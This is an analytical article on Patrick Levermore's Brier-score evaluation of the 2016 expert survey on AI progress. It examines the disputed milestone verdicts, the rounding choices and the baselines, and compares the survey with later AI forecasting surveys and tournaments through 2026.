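# Patrick Levermore's work on scoring AI forecasts and on AI governance

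## Patrick Levermore and the 2016 survey of AI researchers

Patrick Levermore is an AI policy researcher based in Britain. He has worked at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and other organisations, and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In April 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, listed him as a Senior Policy Manager.

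Levermore wrote his two main pieces while at Rethink Priorities. The organisation's *Publications* page for him lists one report, *AI Safety Bounties*, written between January and June 2023, which proposed paying outsiders to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The better-known piece is a blog post of 1 March 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. Levermore (2023) checked which short-term predictions in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers had come true, and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21 for accuracy. He warned readers that he had written the post quickly and without the checking that Rethink Priorities gives its research reports. The meaning of the score depends on which researchers were asked, how the question was put, and how a Brier score works.

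### The survey and its headline forecast

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied, or about 21%.

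Four in five of those invited did not reply, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. The team tried to reduce this risk by keeping the survey to about 12 minutes and leaving its subject out of the invitation. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found little difference in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. This rules out a large bias from those traits, but there could still be bias from something the team did not measure, such as enthusiasm for the field.

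The best-known question was about human-level AI, which the team called "high-level machine intelligence" and defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is more demanding than that of an earlier survey, which required only that a machine do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

People cite two dates for the survey's forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI. Each respondent supplied three points, for example the number of years until a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% after 45 years, or about 2061. The other date comes from the respondents who were asked for years, whose median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. Levermore gives this date as 2056, while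 AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the page with the full results, gives 2057.

Respondents disagreed a good deal about both dates. Those with first degrees from Asia gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. The forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. The team asked some respondents when every human occupation would be fully automatable. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too, so this date should be no later than the date for human-level AI. However, the averaged forecast was 122 years away.

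### Why score the short-term forecasts

Levermore revisited the survey because its results had shaped both general and expert opinion on when advanced AI would arrive. Nobody could check a forecast for the 2050s in 2023, but the same researchers had also predicted much nearer events, and some of those predictions could now be checked. He thought the accuracy of these predictions was probably "somewhat informative" about the accuracy of the long-range ones, and about how far to trust machine-learning researchers' views in general. However, he wrote that he had found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

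Grace and colleagues had anticipated this use of their survey. They questioned whether experts could foresee AI progress at all, since a long study of political experts had found their forecasts worse than crude extrapolation. But they also noted that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and that the average of many people's guesses tends to be more accurate than a random person's guess. They pointed out that many of the near-term forecasts could be checked within a decade, which would provide evidence on whether experts can foresee AI progress. By their averaged curves, respondents expected 20 of the 32 near-term tasks to be feasible within ten years, by mid-2026.

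### The 32 milestones

Some of these 32 tasks, called milestones, involve language, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person or handling phone-banking calls. Others involve games (StarCraft, poker, Angry Birds), robots that fold laundry or outrun the fastest humans over 5 kilometres, mathematics, and pop songs. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones.

According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, the question began "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible". For each task, respondents gave the number of years until there would be a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that it was feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs in the field could get it done within a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would.

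That definition makes the forecasts hard to check, because a task that no lab has done may still be feasible if labs haven't tried it. Angry Birds is a likely example. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that within six years a machine would play new levels better than the best humans. Levermore, writing as PatrickL on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributed the lack of such a machine in 2023 mostly to labs not seriously trying.

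For the milestone that Levermore labels "Write good Python code", for example, the three median answers are 3, 10 and 20 years. Counting from 2016, respondents saw a 10% chance that the task would be feasible by 2019, a 50% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2036. Each figure is a separate median, so it's possible that no respondent gave all three answers. For dates between these, the medians give only a range, so the chance of feasibility by early 2023 was between 10% and 50%.

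The short label also omits much of the task, which was to write concise, efficient and readable code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The system would receive only a description of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Several other milestones have similar conditions, so a judge who reads only the label can easily reach a different verdict from one who reads the full text.

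Each median is based on few people's answers. If all 352 respondents had answered their four questions, each milestone would have drawn 44 answers. Grace and colleagues report at least 24 for each, and the people asked about a given milestone did not all answer the same question.

### A second way of asking

Some respondents, instead of naming years, estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings produced different answers, though in principle they draw out the same belief. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine could produce a hit song within ten years should answer "10 years" when asked for the years and "50%" when asked for the chance. These medians from AI Impacts show the difference.

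| Milestone | Years to 10% chance | Years to 50% chance | Years to 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write good Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 95% | 99% |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 5 | 10 | 20 | 65% | 95% | 99% |
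| Create a top-forty song | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27.5% | 50% | 90% |
| Produce a convincing new Taylor Swift song | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Generate and prove publishable theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The two wordings agree at the ten-year mark for Python but not for the top-forty song. For the song, people who named years put the 50% chance at ten years, while people who named chances gave only 27.5% by then, which is a later forecast.

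AI Impacts reported that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for the chance within a set number of years, both for human-level AI and for most of the tasks and occupations. Respondents asked this way gave human-level AI a median 30% chance within 40 years, while those asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years.

Levermore doubted the word "consistently". He compared ten milestones that had a figure at ten years under both wordings. By his count, the second wording gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. On the forum he summarized his conclusion as "commonly longer", which is fair, but he wrongly counted speech transcription as later. Its figure in the table is 65%, which is higher than 50% and so makes the forecast earlier. The correct split is four later, three the same and three earlier.

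Levermore's sample of ten milestones is also small, and it happens to understate the pattern. The published medians allow the comparison for 24 of the 32 milestones. The second wording gives a later forecast for 15 of these, the same forecast for 5 and an earlier one for 4. The gaps are largest at high probabilities. For six milestones, including laundry, people who named years expected a 90% chance within ten years, while people who named chances put it between 40% and 70%. None of the six was in Levermore's sample. The pattern does have exceptions, as he said, but with perhaps a dozen or two people behind each median, some of them may be luck.

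Levermore scored only the answers given in years. He had little choice in 2023, because the earliest date in the other wording was ten years after the survey. But the wording he scored tends to produce earlier and more confident forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which wording leads to more accurate predictions, and they averaged the two for their own curves.

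### Brier scores and calibration

To grade forecasts that come as probabilities, Levermore used the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

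A forecaster might give a 90% chance that a machine will win at poker by some date and a 50% chance that a robot will fold laundry by then. If only the poker machine arrives, the forecasts are off by 0.1 and 0.5. Those errors square to 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. If only the laundry robot arrives, the errors are 0.9 and 0.5, and their squares, 0.81 and 0.25, average 0.53, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

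It also rewards honesty. If an event really has probability p and the forecaster states f, the score to expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when f equals p, so a forecast above or below what the forecaster believes raises their expected score. The second term depends only on the event. It is 0.25 for an even chance but 0.09 for a one-in-ten chance, so someone who forecasts unlikely events can get a low score without much insight.

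A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who picks each probability at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average, and one who flips a coin to choose either 0% or 100% averages 0.5. The survey's respondents were limited to three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and Patrick Levermore calculated that picking among those at random gives an average score of 0.36. These scores are all easy to beat. A harder comparison is with someone who knows roughly what share of the events will happen but has no idea which ones.

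Calibration, a narrower measure, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.16, and a colleague who could tell the wet days from the dry ones would get a better score. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one failed 90% forecast doesn't prove poor calibration.

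## Judging the milestones and calculating the score

### The cut-off and the rule for counting a milestone

Levermore scored the forecasts in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, but graded what respondents had forecast for 5.5 years. Because a lab could take up to a year to build a working system for a feasible task, Levermore treated what labs had achieved by February 2023 as a guide to what had been feasible a year earlier.

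The missing year matters for milestones whose dates fall close to the cutoff. At 5.5 years, for example, the Angry Birds forecast was still half a year from its 90% date. If Levermore had used 6.5 years and kept the same verdicts, the score would have been 0.23 instead of 0.21.

Levermore checked each milestone only once. Where respondents gave a 10% chance that a task would be feasible within three years, he checked whether a lab had done it by February 2023, not whether it was feasible by the third year.

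Levermore counted a milestone as met if an AI system had passed it and the developer had made this public. This rule is much easier to apply than the survey's own test, but it undercounts because it misses achievements that labs did not disclose and tasks that AI could have done but no one had tried. He acknowledged both problems but did not correct for them, because that would have meant guessing what labs could do in private.

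He judged that labs had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The interval extends further above 10 than below it, as expected from a rule that tends to undercount achievements.

He also needed to know how many milestones the respondents had expected. At 5.5 years their median answers put four milestones below 10%, twenty between 10% and 49%, seven between 50% and 89%, and one at 90%. Taking the bottom and then the top of each band gives a range of about 6 to 17 expected milestones. Levermore narrowed this by eye, guessing a probability for each milestone from where 5.5 years fell among its three dates:

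4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

So respondents expected about nine milestones, and by his count labs had reached ten.

### The disputed verdicts

Several of the 32 verdicts were close calls. The writer Scott Alexander, who was grading the same milestones for an article, challenged some of the verdicts in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, and Levermore answered him point by point. Alexander also passed on objections from Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts.

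**StarCraft.** The milestone requires a machine, working from a video of the screen, to beat the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time. Levermore at first counted it as reached. Alexander objected that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that he had seen no progress since 2019. Levermore agreed and changed his verdict. He thought "the best players" more likely meant the very best than professionals in general, whom AlphaStar did beat more than half the time. AlphaStar had beaten Serral, one of the strongest players in the world, two times out of three, but only with Serral under heavy restrictions.

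Another commenter thought either verdict was reasonable. DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act, so a version without the limit might beat anyone, and a lab could probably train a second system to read the screen. This is a fair argument about feasibility, which the survey asked about, but it depends on guessing how an unbuilt program would perform.

**Explaining game play.** This milestone requires a machine that can explain the moves in any computer game machines play well, in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman. Levermore first judged it not reached. Alexander pointed to Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, and to a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT had explained all its moves before it began making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57,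 an Atari-playing program, play Montezuma's Revenge for ten seconds, and it clearly described what the imagined program was doing and why. He was "just about convinced enough" to change the verdict to reached.

This is weak evidence for a claim about every game. The Montezuma's Revenge test had no real moves to explain, so a fluent answer shows only that ChatGPT can write a plausible explanation. The milestone's wording does help Levermore's case a little, since the explanation only has to *feel* complete to a layman and need not be accurate.

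One milestone was for AI to write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore counted it as not reached, which surprised Alexander, who saw essays as a central use of ChatGPT. Levermore replied that if ChatGPT had earned high marks for a whole essay, somebody would have submitted one and said so publicly. In the cases he had found, a university essay assembled from selected paragraphs barely passed with a mark of 53, and a teacher gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower.

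Readers raised the same objection on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Levermore also posted *Scoring forecasts*. One of them, Zoe, had ChatGPT write 1,200 words on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's example, and asked a friend who teaches history to mark it. It got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark.

Alexander later found an essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he thought met the standard. Levermore agreed, but kept his verdict because he reckoned Bing's AI had come out after his cut-off. He added that counting it would be reasonable, since OpenAI had "pretty obviously" built the underlying model by the cut-off. The survey's definition ignores what labs choose to do, so this is a good reason to count the essay milestone as reached.

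**Python code.** Stein-Perlman objected that the system is supposed to be given only a description and some examples, but Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had trained on public code that included quicksort itself. Levermore replied that "given" most likely refers to what the system receives when someone sets it the task, after training. He noted that the StarCraft milestone includes the phrase "given a video of the screen", which surely doesn't rule out training on anything else.

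Levermore's reading fits the wording of the condition, but the condition seems designed to make the machine work out the algorithm from examples, and a model that has seen quicksort many times can recall it instead. Levermore said he could be convinced otherwise. Stein-Perlman wrote in the same thread that he still felt strongly that language models shouldn't count for the sorting milestones.

**Sorting long lists.** Stein-Perlman had also doubted this verdict, but he deferred to Levermore after reading a draft. Levermore's evidence was an algorithm, not a language model, that sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard method. But the milestone requires a system to *learn* to sort lists much longer than those it trained on, without being given the form of the solution, and a speed test doesn't show that. Levermore noted that nobody had tried to find flaws in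 his reasoning.

Alexander planned to mark the transcription milestone as not reached because machines fell short of the best human transcribers. He had misremembered the question, which asks for the level of a typical human. Levermore judged the milestone reached based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which OpenAI said came very close to professional transcribers. Alexander accepted this judgment.

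AI Impacts' full wording also specifies a variety of accents and a noisy environment. A commenter named Lorenzo tried Whisper on a recording of that kind and thought it did worse than a typical person would, though it was probably better than a typical person on clear speech with standard accents. He leaned towards "not reached". Levermore called his analysis reasonable but kept his own verdict.

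**Translation.** This milestone requires AI to translate about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation, for most types of text and most popular languages. Alexander counted it as reached after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did, though he called this "questionable anecdata". He also knew of an organisation that still paid untrained bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, but conceded that businesses might be slow to change. Neither man had evidence covering most languages or most types of text. Alexander later accepted Levermore's verdicts but said he was least sure about translation.

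**Angry Birds.** Nobody claimed that a machine had beaten the best human players. A commenter named Adam argued that the task still seemed achievable, and that Levermore was making the forecasts look better than they were by requiring a public achievement. Respondents had expected labs to reach nine milestones and labs had reached ten, so every further feasible task would show that respondents had been too cautious.

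Levermore, replying as PatrickL, agreed that this was a weakness. After less than 15 minutes' thought, he roughly guessed that there was a 40–50% chance that leading labs would have managed two of four tasks if they had tried them a year earlier. The tasks were Angry Birds, folding laundry, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and beating the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played.

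Alexander did his own grading and, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted 11 milestones as reached, Levermore's ten plus the essay. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two men had already argued over the hard cases and changed each other's minds.

### The calculation

The survey gives three dates for each milestone, each with its own probability, but a Brier score needs only one probability. Levermore used the highest probability whose date had passed 5.5 years after the survey. The Python code milestone, for example, had a 10% chance of being met within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he scored it as a 10% forecast. He rounded up, to 10%, only when the 10% date had not yet arrived.

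Every forecast is then 10%, 50% or 90%. A 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.01 if the milestone isn't reached and 0.81 if it is, and a 90% forecast has the reverse. A 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 either way. Readers can recalculate the whole score from Levermore's table of dates and verdicts.

| Forecast at 5.5 years | Scored as | Milestones | Reached | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
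| Under 10% | 10% | 4 | 0 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
| 10% to 49% | 10% | 20 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01 = 5.00 |
| 50% to 89% | 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Total | | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which Levermore reports as 0.21.

Six milestones account for more than 70% of the total score. Labs reached all six, although the forecast for each counted as only a 10% chance. The six milestones are making a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining game play. The only confident forecast was for poker, and it came true.

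### How much the verdicts matter

Levermore first published a score of 0.19. On 3 March 2023, two days after posting, he changed the StarCraft milestone to "not reached" and the game play milestone to "reached". The number of milestones reached stayed at ten, and the score rose to 0.21.

The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because the forecast was 50%, which adds 0.25 to the total whatever the outcome. The whole increase came from game play, where the squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81. This raised the total from 6.00 to 6.80 and the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125, so the published figure depends on one of the weakest pieces of evidence in the thread.

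The old figure of 0.19 still appears throughout Levermore's copy on AI Impacts' Substack newsletter. The LessWrong copy gives 0.21 in its summary but 0.19 at one point further down.

The same arithmetic works for the other disputes. This table shows how changing only one verdict would affect the score of 0.2125.

| Milestone | Scored as | Levermore's verdict | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
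| StarCraft | 50% | Not reached | 0.2125 |
| Angry Birds | 50% | Not reached | 0.2125 |
| Sorting long lists | 50% | Reached | 0.2125 |
| Explaining game play | 10% | Reached | 0.1875 |
| Python code | 10% | Reached | 0.1875 |
| Transcription | 10% | Reached | 0.1875 |
| Translation | 10% | Not reached | 0.2375 |
| School essay | 10% | Not reached | 0.2375 |

Levermore did the essay calculation himself and reported 11 milestones and a score of 0.24. If a strict judge rejected game play, Python and transcription, and left the other judgments unchanged, the score would fall to about 0.14. A lenient judge who kept those three and added translation and the essay would get about 0.26.

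The respondents score better under the strict judge because three quarters of the forecasts count as 10%, and low forecasts score well when few milestones are judged to have been met. The score therefore partly measures how demanding the judge is.

It also weakens Adam's objection. Three of the four tasks that Levermore thought labs might have managed if they had tried (Angry Birds, laundry and the Atari games) had 50% forecasts, so counting them as feasible would raise the number of milestones reached without changing the score. Counting the fourth, Go, would worsen the score by 0.025.

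### Checking the rounding

Levermore worried that his rounding was unfair to the respondents because it treats a 49% forecast as 10%, which worsens their score when the milestone is reached. In a garbled footnote, he seems to estimate that his shortcuts raised the score by 5–10%. He suggested that a better analysis would estimate the probability at 5.5 years for each milestone.

A simple way to do this is to draw straight lines between the dates in his table, starting from 0% at the time of the survey. For Python code, 5.5 years is 2.5 years into the seven-year gap between the 10% and 50% dates, so the forecast is 10% + (2.5/7) × 40%, or about 24%. Straight lines are a crude assumption, and the dates are group medians rather than one person's beliefs, but the method uses information that rounding discards.

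Recalculating all 32 forecasts this way, with Levermore's verdicts unchanged, gives 9.16 expected milestones. That is close to his estimate by eye and well above the 6.8 implied by the rounded forecasts he scored. The squared errors add up to 6.92, for a score of 0.216.

So the rounding did not hurt the respondents overall, because the more precise forecasts score very slightly worse. The precise forecasts do better on most of the milestones that labs reached, as Levermore expected, but lose a little more on those they didn't reach.

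Angry Birds worsens the most. Its forecast rises from 50% to 80% and its squared error from 0.25 to 0.64, an increase larger than the whole difference between the two totals. With straight lines, the score therefore depends more on whether labs had failed at Angry Birds or never seriously tried. If the task was feasible, the recalculated score falls to 0.198. The essay matters less than it did under rounding, because its forecast is now 38%, and accepting it raises the recalculated score only to 0.224.

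## What the score says about forecasts of AI

Levermore concluded that the respondents had done "a fairly good job of forecasting". For comparison, he calculated what other forecasts would have scored on the same milestones. He imagined respondents who expected every milestone 1.2 or 1.5 times later than the real ones did, or sooner by the same factors. He also randomly reassigned the real forecasts among the milestones. The right-hand column below is recalculated from his table of dates and verdicts, using the rounding rule he describes.

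| Forecast | Levermore's score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.243 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.233 |
| The real forecasts | 0.21 | 0.213 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.230 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.253 |
| Real forecasts shuffled among milestones | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.267 (average of all shuffles) |
| 28% for every milestone | not given | 0.216 |
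| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Random probabilities from 0% to 100% | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| Random choice of 10%, 50% or 90% | 0.36 | 0.357 |

The real forecasts score best in both columns, but by a smaller margin in the recalculation. Levermore's figures for the later dates match his table only if forecasts under 10% count as 0%, but he writes in a footnote that he rounded them up to 10%. His figures for the sooner dates don't match the table under either rule. In the recalculation, the real forecasts score better than the stretched and shrunk versions by 0.02 to 0.04, and reversing a single verdict can change the score by 0.025.

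The rounding also makes this a weak test. Respondents gave the Python code milestone a 50% chance of being met within ten years. Making that estimate 1.5 times earlier moves it to 6.7 years, which is still after the 5.5-year cut-off, so the forecast still counts as 10%. Twenty of the 32 milestones count as 10% forecasts in all five versions. Levermore suggested trusting estimates slightly less if they are more than 1.5 times earlier or later than the respondents', but the 12 milestones that do change give little support for that.

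### Random guesses and a constant forecast

Levermore, writing as PatrickL, disagreed with a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum about what a random guesser would score. He preferred 0.36, the score for guesses limited to the survey's three probabilities, and argued that even his stretched and shrunk versions did "a fair bit better than random". But random guessing is a weak baseline. Even on his own figures, answering 50% every time ties with or beats three of his four altered versions.

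A forecast based only on the overall pace is harder to beat. Respondents expected about nine of the 32 milestones, or 28%, to be reached, and a constant forecast of 28% scores 0.216, against 0.213 for the respondents. With linear interpolation between the survey's dates instead of rounding, the respondents also score 0.216. The disputed verdicts can change which forecast does better. If the school essay counts as reached, the respondents score 0.238 and the constant forecast scores 0.230.

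The 28% used in the constant forecast comes from the respondents. They expected labs to reach nine milestones, and labs reached ten. That is a good estimate of the overall pace, and better than the 16 implied by answering 50% throughout. "Fairly good" is accurate for that estimate but generous for the 32 separate forecasts, which added almost nothing to it.

### Which areas would move fastest

Levermore also thought that the shuffled forecasts' score of 0.31 should make readers lean slightly towards believing that the respondents knew which areas of AI would progress fastest. But he shuffled only once, and that shuffle scored worse than most. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.267, with a standard deviation of about 0.034. Roughly one shuffle in six scores as badly as his, and about 11% match or beat the real forecasts.

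So the score is weak evidence that respondents had some knowledge, since luck would produce a result this good about one time in nine. Labs also reached a larger share of the milestones that respondents thought more likely: four of the eight given at least an even chance, and six of the other 24.

The respondents, however, made a fairly systematic mistake about which areas of AI would move fastest. Levermore judged that AI had moved faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. Labs reached six milestones whose forecasts were counted as 10%, and five of these involved language or code. The four milestones that labs missed despite a forecast of 50% were three games and the laundry robot.

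### The milestones in December 2026

Levermore expected that another five years would roughly double the data and provide a good test of the 50% forecasts. More than three and a half of those years have passed. In a comment under *Scoring forecasts*, he said he would probably update the post in a year, but the only revision marked on it is dated 3 March 2023.

In his table, 28 of the 32 milestones have a 50% date within ten years of the survey, and for 15 of these that date is exactly ten years after it, in mid-2026. Under his one-year rule, anything that labs have achieved by December 2026 was feasible by late 2025, about 9.5 years after the survey. A milestone that labs haven't reached yet can still count as feasible by mid-2026 if somebody reaches it by mid-2027. By linear interpolation between the dates, respondents expected about 17 of the 32 milestones to be feasible by late 2025.

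**Publishable theorems.** This milestone had the latest 50% date in the survey, 2066. It asks for a machine that can routinely and autonomously come up with and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results show that AI can routinely prove such theorems. A strict judge could say the milestone has not been fully met, because people had posed those problems, but the forecast was still decades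 too late for the proofs, which are the harder half of the task.

The Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, had the second-latest 50% date in the survey: 2051, which was 35 years away. To meet the milestone, a machine must do as well as the best human entrants on problems that already have known solutions. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for schools. By September 2026, according to Todd, they scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check. A lab with these systems would surely meet the survey's test of feasibility, so the respondents' date was about 25 years too late.

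The respondents did much better on the school essay, which had its 50% date in 2023. Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, met the standard, though he had not looked into it in depth. He also believed that OpenAI already had the model by his cut-off, which would make the essay feasible close to the respondents' date or somewhat before it.

The laundry and top-forty song milestones are harder to settle. Respondents gave the laundry milestone a 90% chance of being met by mid-2026. It requires a machine to match an ordinary clothes-shop worker in speed as well as neatness, so a video of a robot folding shirts is not enough without a timed comparison. For the song milestone, the system must produce a finished recording good enough to reach the American top forty. A chart position would prove that a machine can do this, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that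 it can't, since listeners also care who is singing.

A full rescoring would need careful verdicts on all 32 forecasts, but their dates are enough to tell which verdicts can affect the score. At the ten-year mark, Levermore's rounding rule gives 19 of the forecasts, including the song, a probability of 50%, so each adds 0.25 to the total whether or not it came true. Nine others get 90%, and on his 2023 verdicts labs have already achieved four of them. The remaining five are phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the Atari games with 20 minutes' practice, and laundry.

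Suppose the two mathematics milestones count as feasible and the other two with very late dates (writing a New York Times bestseller and translating a newly discovered language) do not. The respondents' ten-year score is then 0.20 if all five of the remaining confident forecasts came true and 0.33 if none did. They beat a forecaster who gives every milestone a 50% chance only if at least four of the five came true.

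Three of the five are games, and for at least one of them, Angry Birds, Levermore thought labs had mostly not tried. His rule of counting only public achievements made little difference to the score in 2023, but at ten years it could determine whether the respondents score well or badly.

### What later forecasters expected

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016 the averaged forecast gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2061. The 738 respondents in 2022 put that date at 2060, only one year earlier despite six years of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in October 2023, 2,778 researchers put it at 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. An expert forecast that moves 13 years in one year is not a reliable guide to the 2050s, however well it scored on the near-term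 tasks.

The 2022 survey repeated the milestones, and one commenter on the forum called the new answers "total garbage", since respondents predicted that several tasks were still years away, but ChatGPT achieved them within months. Levermore, who took only a quick look at the data, agreed that many of the forecasts looked bad and that respondents seemed "pretty poorly clued up on recent developments", because they gave future dates for milestones that he had judged already met. But he thought some medians were "not terrible", citing the top-forty song, which moved from ten years away to about five, and answering open-ended questions, which moved from ten to about three.

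Neither is much of a revision, since ten years from 2016 and five years from 2022 are almost the same date. Levermore judged that labs had reached the milestone for open-ended questions by February 2023. Under his one-year rule, it was therefore already feasible when the 2022 respondents placed it three years away.

He had also wanted forecasts from several kinds of people on the same questions, to compare them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast important events, was already running a similar project. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting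 tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
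| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who had the better general records, did so by more. This is based on only four outcomes, all driven by the same wave of better language models. But both groups were too optimistic about two other technologies, so their error on AI was not simply caution about technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts, and machines captured far less carbon dioxide from the air than either group expected.

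Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The 2016 respondents fared much the same against a constant forecast. The institute attributes part of the formulas' success to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not by enough to show that the median beat the extended trend. The 2016 respondents already had this advantage, because Levermore scored their medians.

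The institute has also run a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In spring 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80% success, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, the organisation that runs the test, reported that a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

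Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. The median answer in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on its panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Todd, a member of the panel, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. He also reports where his own published views were right and wrong. He notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth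 or employment by now.

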